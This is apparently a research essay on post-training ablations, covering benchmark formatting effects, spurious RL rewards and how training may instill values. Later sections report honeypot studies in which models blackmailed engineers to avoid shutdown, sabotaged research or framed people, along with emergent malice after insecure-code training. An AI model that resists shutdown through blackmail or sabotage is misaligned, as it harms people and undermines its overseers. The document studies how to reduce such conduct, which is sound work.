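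The baseline in Tülu 3's data ablations may be slightly inflated, because its average of 60.1 matches the best of the five seeds, while the table has a single result for each reduced dataset. The best of five runs is typically 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, or less than 0.2 points here, so this bias would explain only a small part of the drops of 1.2 to 2.1 points. The same practice would matter much more at 70B, where the best of the three runs scored 72.6, 1.1 points above their mean. Comparing that run with a single run of an ablated recipe would overstate the value of whatever the team removed by about that much.

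Choosing the luckiest run makes sense when the aim is to release a good model, because users get those exact weights. But a claim about a training stage is about what the recipe does on average, and the luck won't repeat. Retraining the winning recipe with a new seed and reporting only the new score corrects for this.

Tuning creates a similar bias, since every setting a team tries is another chance to get a high score. When Lambert and colleagues compared preference algorithms, they tried more settings for length-normalized DPO, the version they adopted, than for the other algorithms. It is reasonable to tune a promising method more when resources are limited, but part of its lead may come from the extra attempts. A stage ablation has the same bias if developers don't retune the ablated pipeline. In a fair comparison, developers try the same number of settings for the full and ablated pipelines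 and choose each pipeline's settings by its final score, because a better SFT score does not always lead to a better model after RL.

### Gains and losses inside an average

An average can also hide real changes. Between the SFT checkpoint and the final model, Tülu 3 8B's overall average rose by more than 4 points, while its average on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 85.5. Most of that drop came with DPO. The 70B model's safety average fell from 94.4 to 88.3 while its overall average rose by 3.4 points. A developer who looked only at the overall average would miss the drop in safety, which matters to anyone studying how the model learned to refuse.

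The same thing can happen within one benchmark. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 pairs of models, before and after some form of further training, question by question. They call it forgetting ($F$) when a model answers a question correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, and backward transfer ($BT$) when the reverse happens. The change in accuracy is only the difference between the two, so equal gains and losses leave the score where it was:

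$$a_{\text{post}} - a_{\text{pre}} = BT - F$$

Counting questions this way creates a new problem on multiple-choice tests, where some changes are just lucky guesses that went wrong the second time. Two models that guess at random on two-option questions will show 25% forgetting without knowing anything. Harmon and colleagues correct for this by assuming that a model either knows the answer or picks uniformly among the $k$ options. The share of questions it gets right by luck is then $(1-a_{\text{pre}})/(k-1)$, and the forgetting expected from chance alone is

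$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

They subtract this from the observed forgetting and set any negative result to zero. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% because 10% of the answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way. Lucky guesses made up about 6.7% of the original answers, and 30% of those would now be wrong, so chance explains 2 points and the adjusted forgetting is 8%. (The paper's text gives about 6% for this example, which doesn't match its formula.)

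With this correction, instruction tuning produced low to moderate forgetting, where "moderate" means roughly 10% to 20% of questions. Forgetting was greatest on questions about culture and general knowledge, while mathematics improved substantially. Training base models to reason produced similar forgetting and larger gains. For models specialized in code, the question-by-question measure showed much more forgetting than the fall in average accuracy suggested, enough to move some subjects from low to moderate.

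These comparisons mostly use released models that differ in their data, size and training method, so they don't isolate the effect of one stage. Harmon and colleagues also caution that forgetting may mean only that a model no longer produces an answer it still stores.

The correction has limits too, because models rarely guess uniformly and the researchers sampled the responses with some randomness, so even an unchanged model would answer some questions differently the second time. As a check, they counted only the changes that appeared consistently across pairs of evaluation seeds, and found the same overall trends. A stage ablation can use a simpler control. A team can train the full pipeline twice with different seeds and count how many answers differ between the two models to learn how many changes to expect when no stage is missing.

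### Do results from small models carry over?

Small models are cheap enough to retrain many times, which can help with the sample-size problem. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports about 240 training runs, which cost roughly $705 in computing. The study, called oxRL, compares post-training algorithms on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, changing the objective while keeping most of the training setup the same. Because these models are already assistants, the experiments measure the effect of additional training on mathematics problems rather than the effect of a stage in a pipeline that starts from a base model.

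The table gives accuracy on GSM8K. Strict scoring requires the answer in a set format, while flexible scoring looks for the number elsewhere in the response. IPO, KTO and SimPO are alternatives to DPO. SimPO uses no reference model and adjusts for response length.

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
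| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under strict scoring, SimPO goes from last place at 1.5B to first at 7B, and SFT goes from first to last. Li attributes the reversal to model size. But SimPO's first place at 7B depends on the scoring method, and under flexible scoring it comes fourth. The reversal between SFT and DPO depends less on the scoring method. Under strict scoring, SFT leads DPO by 5.3 points at 1.5B, and DPO leads SFT by 7.4 points at 7B. Flexible scoring narrows DPO's lead at 7B to 4.7 points.

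There are two reasons for caution about the 7B results. First, the 7B models used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, while the 1.5B models had all their weights trained. A test at 3B found little difference between the two approaches, but Li did not have the budget to repeat it at 7B. Second, each 7B method has in effect only one run. A bug gave the data-loading code the same seed every time, so supposedly independent runs came out identical, with a standard deviation of zero. Li found the bug afterwards and retrained the 1.5B models and some of the 3B ones. At 1.5B, SimPO originally scored 43.4, but its three independent repeats scored 36.9, 38.1 and 41.1. DPO's original score was also higher than all three of its repeats.

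Li also trained standard DPO and 19 other preference methods at 1.5B, with five seeds each, and found that none significantly outperformed standard DPO. The methods may still differ in quality, since the best, ORPO, led by 4.1 points but missed the strict significance threshold Li used to account for 19 comparisons. Li says the study had 80% power to detect one-point effects. But DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 in this experiment. With that much noise, detecting a one-point difference would take about 81 runs per method by the formula above. In the three repeats after the bug fix, DPO's standard deviation was only 0.61, which would require about 6 runs per method. Both estimates are for the same algorithm at the same model size, which shows that a handful of runs can give a poor estimate of the noise.

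The differences between methods also nearly vanished outside the training task. At 1.5B parameters, the scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 on MATH. With 5,000 problems and accuracies near 27%, the standard error of each MATH score is about 0.6 points, so the order of the scores on MATH is very weak evidence of which method is better.

The SFT and DPO results matter most for developers who run ablations on small models, because a team choosing between the two for this task would pick SFT at 1.5B and DPO at 7B. More seeds at 1.5B would only have made the team more confident in a choice that looks wrong at 7B. Small models are still useful for finding bugs and discarding methods that fail badly, but the team would also have discarded SimPO at 1.5B, even though it improved the 7B model's strict score by 10 points. A claim about a stage in a large model therefore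 needs at least some runs at that size, where repeats are most expensive.

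## How much of a score drop is formatting?

Repeating a training run with new seeds shows whether a score drop is more than random variation between seeds, but a consistent drop can still come from answer formatting. If a model trained without SFT never puts its answer where the scoring program searches for it, the model loses those points with every seed.

### From text to score

A benchmark turns text into a score in several steps, and a model capable of answering correctly can lose the point at any of them.

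The evaluation software first builds a prompt by putting the question into a template, sometimes with instructions about the answer's format or a few solved examples. For an assistant, it also adds the chat template. Base models can handle the chat template's markup badly. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen's official chat template substantially lowered the scores of two Qwen base models.

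The model then writes until it produces a stop token, which ends the response, or reaches a length limit. A base model may answer correctly, fail to stop, and then invent and answer a second question. A program that takes the last number in the text as the answer then picks up the wrong one. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) tested several open models and reports that almost all the outputs of one small base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, ran to the limit of 2,048 tokens.

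Next, a program called an answer extractor finds the answer in the text. Lyu gives the example of a multiple-choice question about a runner's average speed. The base model Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." An RL-trained version of the same model ended with B inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around a result. Both answers are correct, but if the extractor reads only boxes, only the second model gets the point.

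The last step compares the extracted answer with the correct one. A strict comparison may reject 0.5 when the answer key has 1/2. Where no key exists, another language model often grades the response, and its biases about length and tone affect the score. For refusals, the simplest scorer searches for phrases such as "I cannot". It misses refusals that are worded differently, and it counts a response as a refusal when the response apologizes and then gives the dangerous instructions.

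Changing the chat template can affect scores about as much as removing a whole dataset. While developing Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues trained Llama 3.0 on the same intermediate SFT data with five chat templates. Average scores ranged from 51.6, with Llama 3's own template, to 53.0, with a version of the Tülu template that ends each assistant message with a stop token instead of a line break. That 1.4-point range is slightly larger than the 1.2 points the final 8B model lost when trained without real user conversations. However, the other four templates scored within 0.4 points of each other, close to the spread between seeds, so most of the evidence for a template effect is the low score of Llama 3's template. The team didn't adopt the best template, to avoid inconsistencies with later training stages.

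### Readable answers and correct answers

Since an unreadable answer counts as wrong, accuracy is a product of two numbers:

$$\text{accuracy} = P(\text{readable answer}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{readable})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model gives a readable answer to half the questions and gets 60% of those right. Its accuracy is $0.50 \times 0.60 = 0.30$. After SFT, 96% of its answers are readable and 65% of those are correct, for an accuracy of $0.96 \times 0.65 = 0.624$. The gain of 0.324 splits into two parts:

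$$(0.96 - 0.50) \times 0.60 \;+\; 0.96 \times (0.65 - 0.60) = 0.276 + 0.048$$

Readability accounts for 85% of the gain. A developer who removed SFT would see accuracy fall by 32 points and might conclude that SFT had taught the model a lot about the subject.

This split is approximate, partly because the two factors interact, so the result depends on which one is changed first. Changing correctness first gives 0.025 for correctness and 0.299 for readability.

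The bigger problem is that the readable answers are not a random sample. On 100 questions, the base model gave 50 readable answers, of which 30 were right. The calculation applies the same 60% accuracy to the other 50. Perhaps those were the hard questions, on which the model wrote long calculations and ran out of room, and it could solve only 10 of them. Then it could solve 40 in total and the SFT model can solve at least 62, so the gain in correctness is over 20 points. If it could instead solve 35 of the 50, it could already solve 65 before SFT, and SFT may have improved only its formatting. The observed numbers are the same in both cases, which is why *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) calls the identity descriptive and not causal.

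A better method is to score the same responses twice, using a strict rule and a lenient rule for extracting the answer. Chang and colleagues did this for small assistants before and after 100 steps of GRPO on GSM8K. Their strict rule takes the number after "####". Their lenient rule does the same but falls back on the last number in the response if the marker is missing. The gain in the strict score equals the gain in the lenient score plus any reduction in the gap between the two scores.

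| Model | Strict score before | Strict score after | Part from the shrinking gap | Part from the lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11.1 | 75.4 | 59.7 | 4.6 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 10.2 | 41.5 | 26.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.7 | 91.6 | 14.1 | −0.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 65.6 | 85.4 | 15.8 | 4.1 |

By this measure, most of each gain is formatting. Lenient scoring can also be wrong, since the last number in a response may not be the model's final answer. The researchers therefore had people check responses in three settings, and in all three the strict score rose more than the number of correct final answers did.

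The share of a score change that comes from formatting can change as training continues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also found that a short RL run on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct mostly made answers easier to extract. After another 2,000 steps, however, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. A team that ablates a short RL stage could therefore underestimate what a model would learn from a longer one.

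Lyu looked at larger gains, in four 7B models that were trained with RL on mathematics but also seemed to improve on multiple-choice exams in other subjects. With extractors copied from public code, the average gain was 22.5 points. With a single extractor that accepts an answer either in a box or in plain text, the gain on the same outputs was only 4.0 points. Pooled over all comparisons, 82% of the reported gain was formatting. The figure was 77% when language models read the responses in place of the extractor.

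That share varies between RL runs. Lyu estimated it at 2% for a 32B model trained with a different recipe, with a 95% interval from about −19% to 20%. The 32B base model already put nearly every answer in a box when asked, so RL had little formatting to change. The choice of answer extractor matters just as much. For the same outputs from one pair of models on 500 science questions, the gain was 30.6 points with two extractors that read only boxes, 9.8 with Lyu's own, and 1.0 with one that also picks up letters in the text. With another, which searches for a line beginning "Answer:" that the models were not prompted to write, the score fell by 1.8 points.

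Lyu wrote the prompts and chose which extractors to apply to these exams, so the 82% does not describe any published result. But the same thing could happen in published work, because developers got 13 of 17 comparable results in recent releases by extracting answers from generated text. They got only one from the probabilities the model gave to the options, and the releases don't explain how they got the other three.

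### The superficial alignment hypothesis

These results fit an older and broader idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which formats to use with people. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023, after they fine-tuned a base model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples and found that the result, LIMA, followed instructions well. If the hypothesis were entirely true, a stage ablation would measure little except formatting. Later researchers tested it in three different ways, partly because its key terms had no exact definition.

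In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that need several facts. Scores kept rising with the number of examples $D$, roughly in proportion to $D^{1/b}$ for some constant $b$. If post-training only taught style, a small number of examples should have been enough. When the researchers had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error, they found that formatting errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors continued to fall.

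The same study shows how a judge can miss this. One Llama 3 8B model was trained on LIMA's 1,000 chat examples and another on 1,000 mathematics examples. The chat model solved 14.7% of GSM8K and the mathematics model 46.5%, yet GPT-4o preferred the chat model's responses 84.4% of the time and the mathematics model's 0.24% of the time. The judge did favor the more accurate model on the multi-fact questions, but the early support for the hypothesis came largely from preference comparisons like these.

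**A change to the last layer only.** Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, asked how much of post-training fits into a model's final step. A language model processes the text through many layers and ends with a list of numbers, $f_b(x)$. An output matrix $W_b$ then turns that list into a score for every possible next token. The researchers froze everything in the base model and trained only an addition to that matrix:

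$$\text{scores} = (W_b + \Delta W_b)\, f_b(x)$$

They trained $\Delta W_b$ to match the finished assistant's next-token probabilities. The modified model can therefore output different words, but it processes the preceding text as before. They call whatever it gains "superficial knowledge".

| Llama 2 7B | Base model | With new output matrix | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
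| Truthful and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Toxicity score | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Harmfulness score | 3.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Averaged over the 7B and 13B models, the new matrix recovered 58% of the gain in mathematics, 78% of the gain in truthfulness, and all of the gain in safety and toxicity. In one example of the shortfall in mathematics, the modified model was asked for the total cost of some pastries. It set out the problem step by step like an assistant and got all three subtotals right, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694. The shortfall in truthfulness comes mainly from the 13B model, which scored 55% against the assistant's 71%.

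The safety result seems to be the most important for anyone who studies values, but it is easy to overinterpret. The modified model and the assistant both have the best scores in the table, so these tests can't show differences that might appear on harder prompts. A change that fits in the output matrix is not necessarily a formatting effect, because a model that refuses where it used to comply has made a different choice, even if the change to its weights is simple. The experiment shows that this choice needs no new processing of the text on these prompts, probably because the base model can already distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones.

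**The shortest program.** Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, gave the hypothesis an exact definition. They measure how much information someone must add to a model with weights $\theta$ before it reaches a score $\delta$ on a task $T$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

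Here $P$ is a program that can use the model, and its length includes any prompts, training examples or extra weights it contains. The hypothesis is then that many difficult tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. No method can compute the true minimum length, so the researchers built many programs and recorded the shortest that reached each score. Some of these contained a prompt, some contained compressed training examples, and the longest contained extra weights.

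The tests covered SmolLM3 3B and two sizes of Olmo 3, mostly using checkpoints from the end of the first stage of pretraining. For Olmo 3, that stage comes before the midtraining mix, which includes instruction data. On their own, these models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of about 545 bytes (4,358 bits) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%, and a 151-kilobyte program raised it only to 78.4%.

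Those two figures help reconcile the 2024 results with the hypothesis, because a little information produces most of the improvement and the last few points require much more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also object to the output-matrix test, since they see no reason to call only changes to the last layer superficial. When they trained the output layer of Olmo 3 7B on GSM8K, the resulting programs were longer and less accurate than their other programs.

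They also compared checkpoints before and after post-training. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, 67.6%. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made almost no difference. On this account, post-training mainly makes existing abilities easier to reach. It may do more than that, because SmolLM3's best score also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8%. However, both models' post-training included the GSM8K training data, which could explain some of the change. There may also be a better program for the pretrained model.

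But a short program can change more than formatting. A 545-byte program can include a worked example, which can show a model how to reason as well as where to put the answer. The new definition makes the hypothesis testable by dropping the distinction between style and skill, which a stage ablation needs. The three main tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following, so the results provide little evidence about values.

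### RL with rewards that ignore correctness

A more direct test is to keep the RL stage and remove the useful information from its reward. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

| Reward given for | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
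| The most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding correct answers yields a score 29.1 points higher than no RL, 15.3 points higher than the box reward, and only 7.7 points higher than the coin toss. An ablation that only removed RL would show the 29.1-point gain, although much of that gain doesn't depend on telling the model which answers are right.

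Even the box reward changes more than formatting. Before RL, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, though it couldn't run the code. It was right 61% of the time when it wrote code and 28% when it didn't. Every reward in the table made code more common at first, usually in over 90% of responses. When the researchers gave the box reward only to responses without Python, it stopped helping. They also got a similar gain without training by making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy to 64.4%. The same sentence cut Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

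It is still unclear why random rewards help. Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's clipping rule, which on average slightly reinforces responses the model already favors. Without clipping, the gains no longer appeared reliably. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a toy problem with two equally good actions, where GRPO drifted toward the action that was more likely at the start and a simpler RL algorithm did not. Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, adds a third explanation based on the strength of the starting model and leaves the question open. Whatever the explanation, the effect depends heavily on the model, since Llama and OLMo 2 models gained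 little or got worse.

In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) ran similar controls on a different Qwen model, Qwen3-4B-Base, using counting problems generated by a program, which makes it less likely that the model had memorized the test questions. Greedy accuracy is measured with the model always picking its most likely next token, and sampled accuracy with some randomness in that choice.

| Training | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy |
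|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 42.5 |
| RL, reward for a stated answer | 63.7 | 60.3 |
| RL, random reward | 47.7 | – |
| RL, reward for a correct answer | 78.7 | 70 to 77 across three prompt sets |

Here only the correctness reward improved greedy accuracy, and the random reward lowered it sharply. That fits the clipping explanation, because Chaudhry's setup makes only one update per batch, which never triggers clipping. But the model and task also differ, and each control was run only once. With sampling instead of greedy decoding, rewarding any stated answer raised scores by almost 18 points. Whether RL's gain looks like formatting can therefore depend on which decoding method the evaluation uses.

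Some gains come from greater reliability rather than formatting or new ability. With 64 attempts per problem, Chaudhry's base model solved 98% of a 100-problem sample, about as many as the models trained with RL. *Reachability Is Not Realization* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) separates the questions a model answers correctly by default from those it can answer within a fixed number of attempts. RL can move a question from the second group to the first by making the model more reliable, and users would notice that improvement.

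Baseline scores that are too low can also inflate gains. In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for the starting model than official or standardized evaluations did. In several cases, the model after RL scored worse than the starting model did under a proper evaluation. They attribute the low baseline scores to prompts, answer parsing, sampling settings and length limits. They acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, because some of the official scores used solved examples in the prompt. Their point still applies to stage ablations, where the ablated model is the baseline. Developers usually design the prompts and extractor around the full model, so any mismatch lowers only the ablated model's score.

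### Controls for formatting

No single control removes every formatting effect, because each deals with a different step between the text and the score.

| Control | What it removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt, in the target format | Ignorance of the expected layout | The examples may also teach the task |
| Scoring by answer probability | Failures to stop or to extract the answer | The model can't reason in writing first |
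| SFT on format alone | Differences in layout between the full and ablated models | Correct answers in the data may teach the task |
| Length-controlled judging | A judge's preference for longer responses | The judge may still favor a certain tone or layout |
| A refusal classifier instead of keyword matching | Dependence on stock phrases | The classifier makes its own mistakes |

The easiest way to control for formatting is to add solved examples to the prompt. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, one example raised the untrained Qwen2.5 1.5B's strict score from 11.1 to 55.5, and the apparent gain from RL shrank from 64 points to 17. But a fair comparison requires giving both models the same prompt, and the RLHF Book's *Lecture 12* notes that evaluators now rarely give examples to post-trained models. In this case, the example lowered the RL-trained model's score from 75.4 to 72.3.

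To score by answer probability, the evaluator computes how likely the model is to produce each option as the next piece of text and takes the most likely one as the answer, without having the model write anything. This works for multiple-choice tests, including questionnaires about values, and it gives a base model a score even if the model would never have written a bare option number. The method suits a reasoning model like Olmo 3 Think poorly, because such a model normally writes out its thoughts before answering. The scores can also reflect a habit of choosing the first option, so evaluators should shuffle the order.

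SFT on format alone is a version of the neutral stage described earlier. The team replaces SFT with brief training on responses that have the right layout but teach nothing about the task, such as responses from another subject, and then runs the later stages as usual. If the final score recovers, the original SFT stage mattered mostly because it put answers in a format the RL reward could score. Results from Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that around 100 examples would be enough. Chang and colleagues showed that such training can be very specific. Changing only the marker before the final answer in the SFT data reversed the model's format preference with all three seeds. A strong format habit can also cause problems, since RL on boxed answers often made a model ignore a request for the other format.

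Length-controlled judging corrects the score after the judge has made its choices. Evaluators fit a statistical model that predicts those choices partly from the difference in length between two responses, then use it to estimate what the win rate would be if the lengths were equal. This matters most for preference optimization, which often makes responses longer. It doesn't correct for a judge that prefers a friendly wrong answer to a terse correct one, as GPT-4o may have done with the LIMA model. When a question has a correct answer, checking responses against that answer is safer.

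The opening words of a response are an especially bad guide to whether the model refused. Chen and colleagues found that the base model and the assistant differed most in roughly the first ten tokens, and that the new output matrix could reproduce almost all of that early difference. Keyword matching depends largely on those tokens, while a classifier scores the whole response on whether it gives the user what they asked for. Suppose keyword matching finds 90 refusals with DPO and 60 without it, while a classifier finds 90 and 85. Then DPO mostly changed how the model phrased its refusals, and at most a small part of the drop from 90 to 60 reflects a change in what the model was willing to do.

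## What would show that a stage taught values?

A good refusal classifier can show that a model refuses more of a test's dangerous requests after DPO. To find out whether DPO taught the model a value, researchers would need to see how it handles requests outside the test and choices that don't involve refusing.

### Stances, test behavior and dispositions

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to care about animal suffering. If the model says it cares when asked, that is a stated stance. If a test question asks what to do about a harmless spider and the model recommends carrying it outside, that is behavior on a test. A disposition is a tendency to give weight to animal suffering wherever it matters, including when the model is planning a menu or ordering pest control and nobody has raised the subject. Only the disposition counts as a value here. Researchers can't observe it directly, so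 they have to infer it from behavior in many situations.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across documents from one speaker. This definition requires consistent values but not identical behavior, since someone can write formally at work and casually with friends. The speaker responds consistently to each kind of situation, so persona and situation together predict behavior. A claim about a model's values is then a prediction about how the model will behave in untested situations.

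A model's stated stances are the easiest evidence to collect and the weakest. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning, a remark about hiding a secret goal. The model completed the remark with "making paperclips". This is a stock bad goal in stories about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged it. More likely, the model supplied an ending that fit. It could supply admirable answers in the same way, so a stage that improves a model's answers to a values questionnaire may have taught it only what a good assistant would say.

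### Carry-over, consistency and survival

Stronger evidence comes from checking whether a behavior carries over to unlike situations, agrees with what the model says, and lasts through later training.

Testing for carry-over requires an out-of-distribution test, one whose situations are unlike the training data. Changing the topic is a small step away from that data. Larger steps change who faces the choice, whether the model can act or only talk, and whether the prompt hints at ethics. Researchers often use honeypot evaluations, staged scenarios that give a model a tempting chance to misbehave. In these scenarios, behaving well can also require the model to give up a goal that its instructions set. Without some sacrifice or conflict, it is easy to mistake a habit for a value. For example, a model trained to end every answer with a polite phrase may keep doing so in new situations, but this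 doesn't show what it would choose.

Consistency means that the model acts in line with the principles it states. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Teaching Claude Why* after training models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should think and act. A model could have learned to recite the constitution without following it. Across many experimental models, those that recalled it better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and did better on a blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the models had partly internalized the content. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the models trained on different amounts of text, since more text could have improved recall and conduct separately. The team also found that models answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently,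 and the gap was still there in Claude Opus 4.5.

To test whether a behavior survives further training, researchers continue training the model on harmless, unrelated material and then measure the behavior again. The result matters for pipelines because most stages are followed by another. Survival doesn't show that a behavior reflects a value, since a formatting habit can also last, and a behavior that disappears may still have reflected one, since people lose values too.

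### Does post-training select a character that already exists?

So far we have assumed that a stage can put a value into a model. Marks and colleagues propose a rival view, the persona selection model. On this view, a model has to learn what many different people, fictional characters and AI systems want and believe in order to predict text well during pretraining. Post-training then draws out and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly interact with. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, because some characters would be more likely than others to give that response to that prompt.

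The view explains why training a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a desire to harm people, even though the training data never mentions harming anyone. Marks and colleagues argue that someone who slips security holes into another person's code is probably malicious. The same code doesn't have this broad effect when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because writing it is then just following instructions. What a stage teaches therefore depends on both the behavior its examples show and what they imply about the character.

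This makes the contrast between formatting and values less clear. If a base model can already play many characters, it may take very little training to switch it from one character, with its values, to another. That would fit the output-matrix experiment by Chen and colleagues, where a change to the last layer recovered the whole gain in safety.

The form of a prompt can also affect which character the model plays. Kutasov and colleagues ran a honeypot about sabotaging cancer research and randomly named the AI either Claude or something else. Misconduct was much more common under the other names. They think the model treats such a prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continues it the way stories about AI usually go. A name is a very superficial cue, and a chat template might work similarly. If so, a control that removes formatting effects would also remove part of a real effect on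 conduct.

"Taught" is also ambiguous. SFT may build a habit of refusing, or it may select a character who refuses and whose values came from pretraining text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* raises the worry that an assistant assembled from fragments of many speakers may have values its developers never intended. The distinction matters for deciding which data to change. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then ran generic chat SFT. Misconduct on honeypots fell significantly compared with SFT alone, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or the other test scenarios.

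*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence from inside the Olmo 3 pipeline. The researchers prompted checkpoints of the 7B model to write about an evil character and about a harmless one, then took the difference in its average internal activity between the two cases. Adding this difference, a "persona vector", to the model's activity while it writes pushes it toward the trait. The earliest usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, although the one for humor barely worked even at the end. Vectors from early checkpoints still worked on Olmo 3 Instruct after SFT, DPO and RL. The vectors for evil and for sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right) lost strength mainly at DPO, while SFT weakened only the one for impoliteness.

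Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume". That seems to go further than the data. Any model that can write a convincing villain must represent villainy somehow, and finding the same representation in the finished assistant doesn't show how the assistant behaves when nobody adds the vector. The representations clearly exist before post-training, but SFT or DPO could still determine which of them the model uses by default, and that default is what people usually mean by a model's values.

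Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the persona explains. The possibilities range from an underlying model that has its own aims and wears the Assistant as a mask to a neutral simulator in which only the character has goals. They also warn that current tools may find reused representations more easily than new ones, which would bias the evidence toward their view. *are we aligning the model or just its mask*, an essay that applies this view to three alignment techniques, finds that its assessment of each depends on how much the persona explains, which remains an open question.

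### Training on good conduct and on reasons for it

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. To find out what kind of training would prevent this, Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets. They measured how often the model misbehaved, averaged over three honeypots that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 was pretrained before the report came out, so it couldn't have read about the scenarios during pretraining.

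| Added training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with good conduct and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

For the 15% result, the team generated scenarios that closely resembled the test and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. Even so, misconduct fell by only a third.

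For the next dataset, the researchers added instructions while generating the responses, such as to oppose deception and acknowledge uncertainty, then deleted them before training. The model in these transcripts also behaved well, but it discussed the ethics of its choice more. This reasoning appeared in the visible response, because the researchers had turned off extended thinking. Misconduct fell to about 3% after training on these transcripts. The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset and got similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

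The advice data is much less like the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only has to discuss it. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defenses do more without human approval. The model declines to name a threshold and suggests ways to speed up the approval process instead. Training on 3 million tokens of such conversations matched the results of training on 85 million tokens of honeypot scenarios. The resulting model also did better than the honeypot-trained models on the overall misalignment measure of a broader automated assessment. This is the study's best evidence of value learning, because training on advice to other people changed what the model did when it faced a dilemma itself.

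The team then removed individual steps from the process that produced the advice data. In the last step, Claude reread each conversation with the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to follow it more closely. When the team left this step out, misconduct was 19%, close to the 22% without any added training. When they instead left out an earlier step that improved the prompts, misconduct was 2%, within the error bars of the full process. Training on advice about dilemmas therefore did little to reduce misconduct unless Claude had rewritten the responses. Kutasov and colleagues think the rewritten responses work because they teach ethical reasoning, but they may also be longer, more careful in tone or better written.

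### Training close to the test

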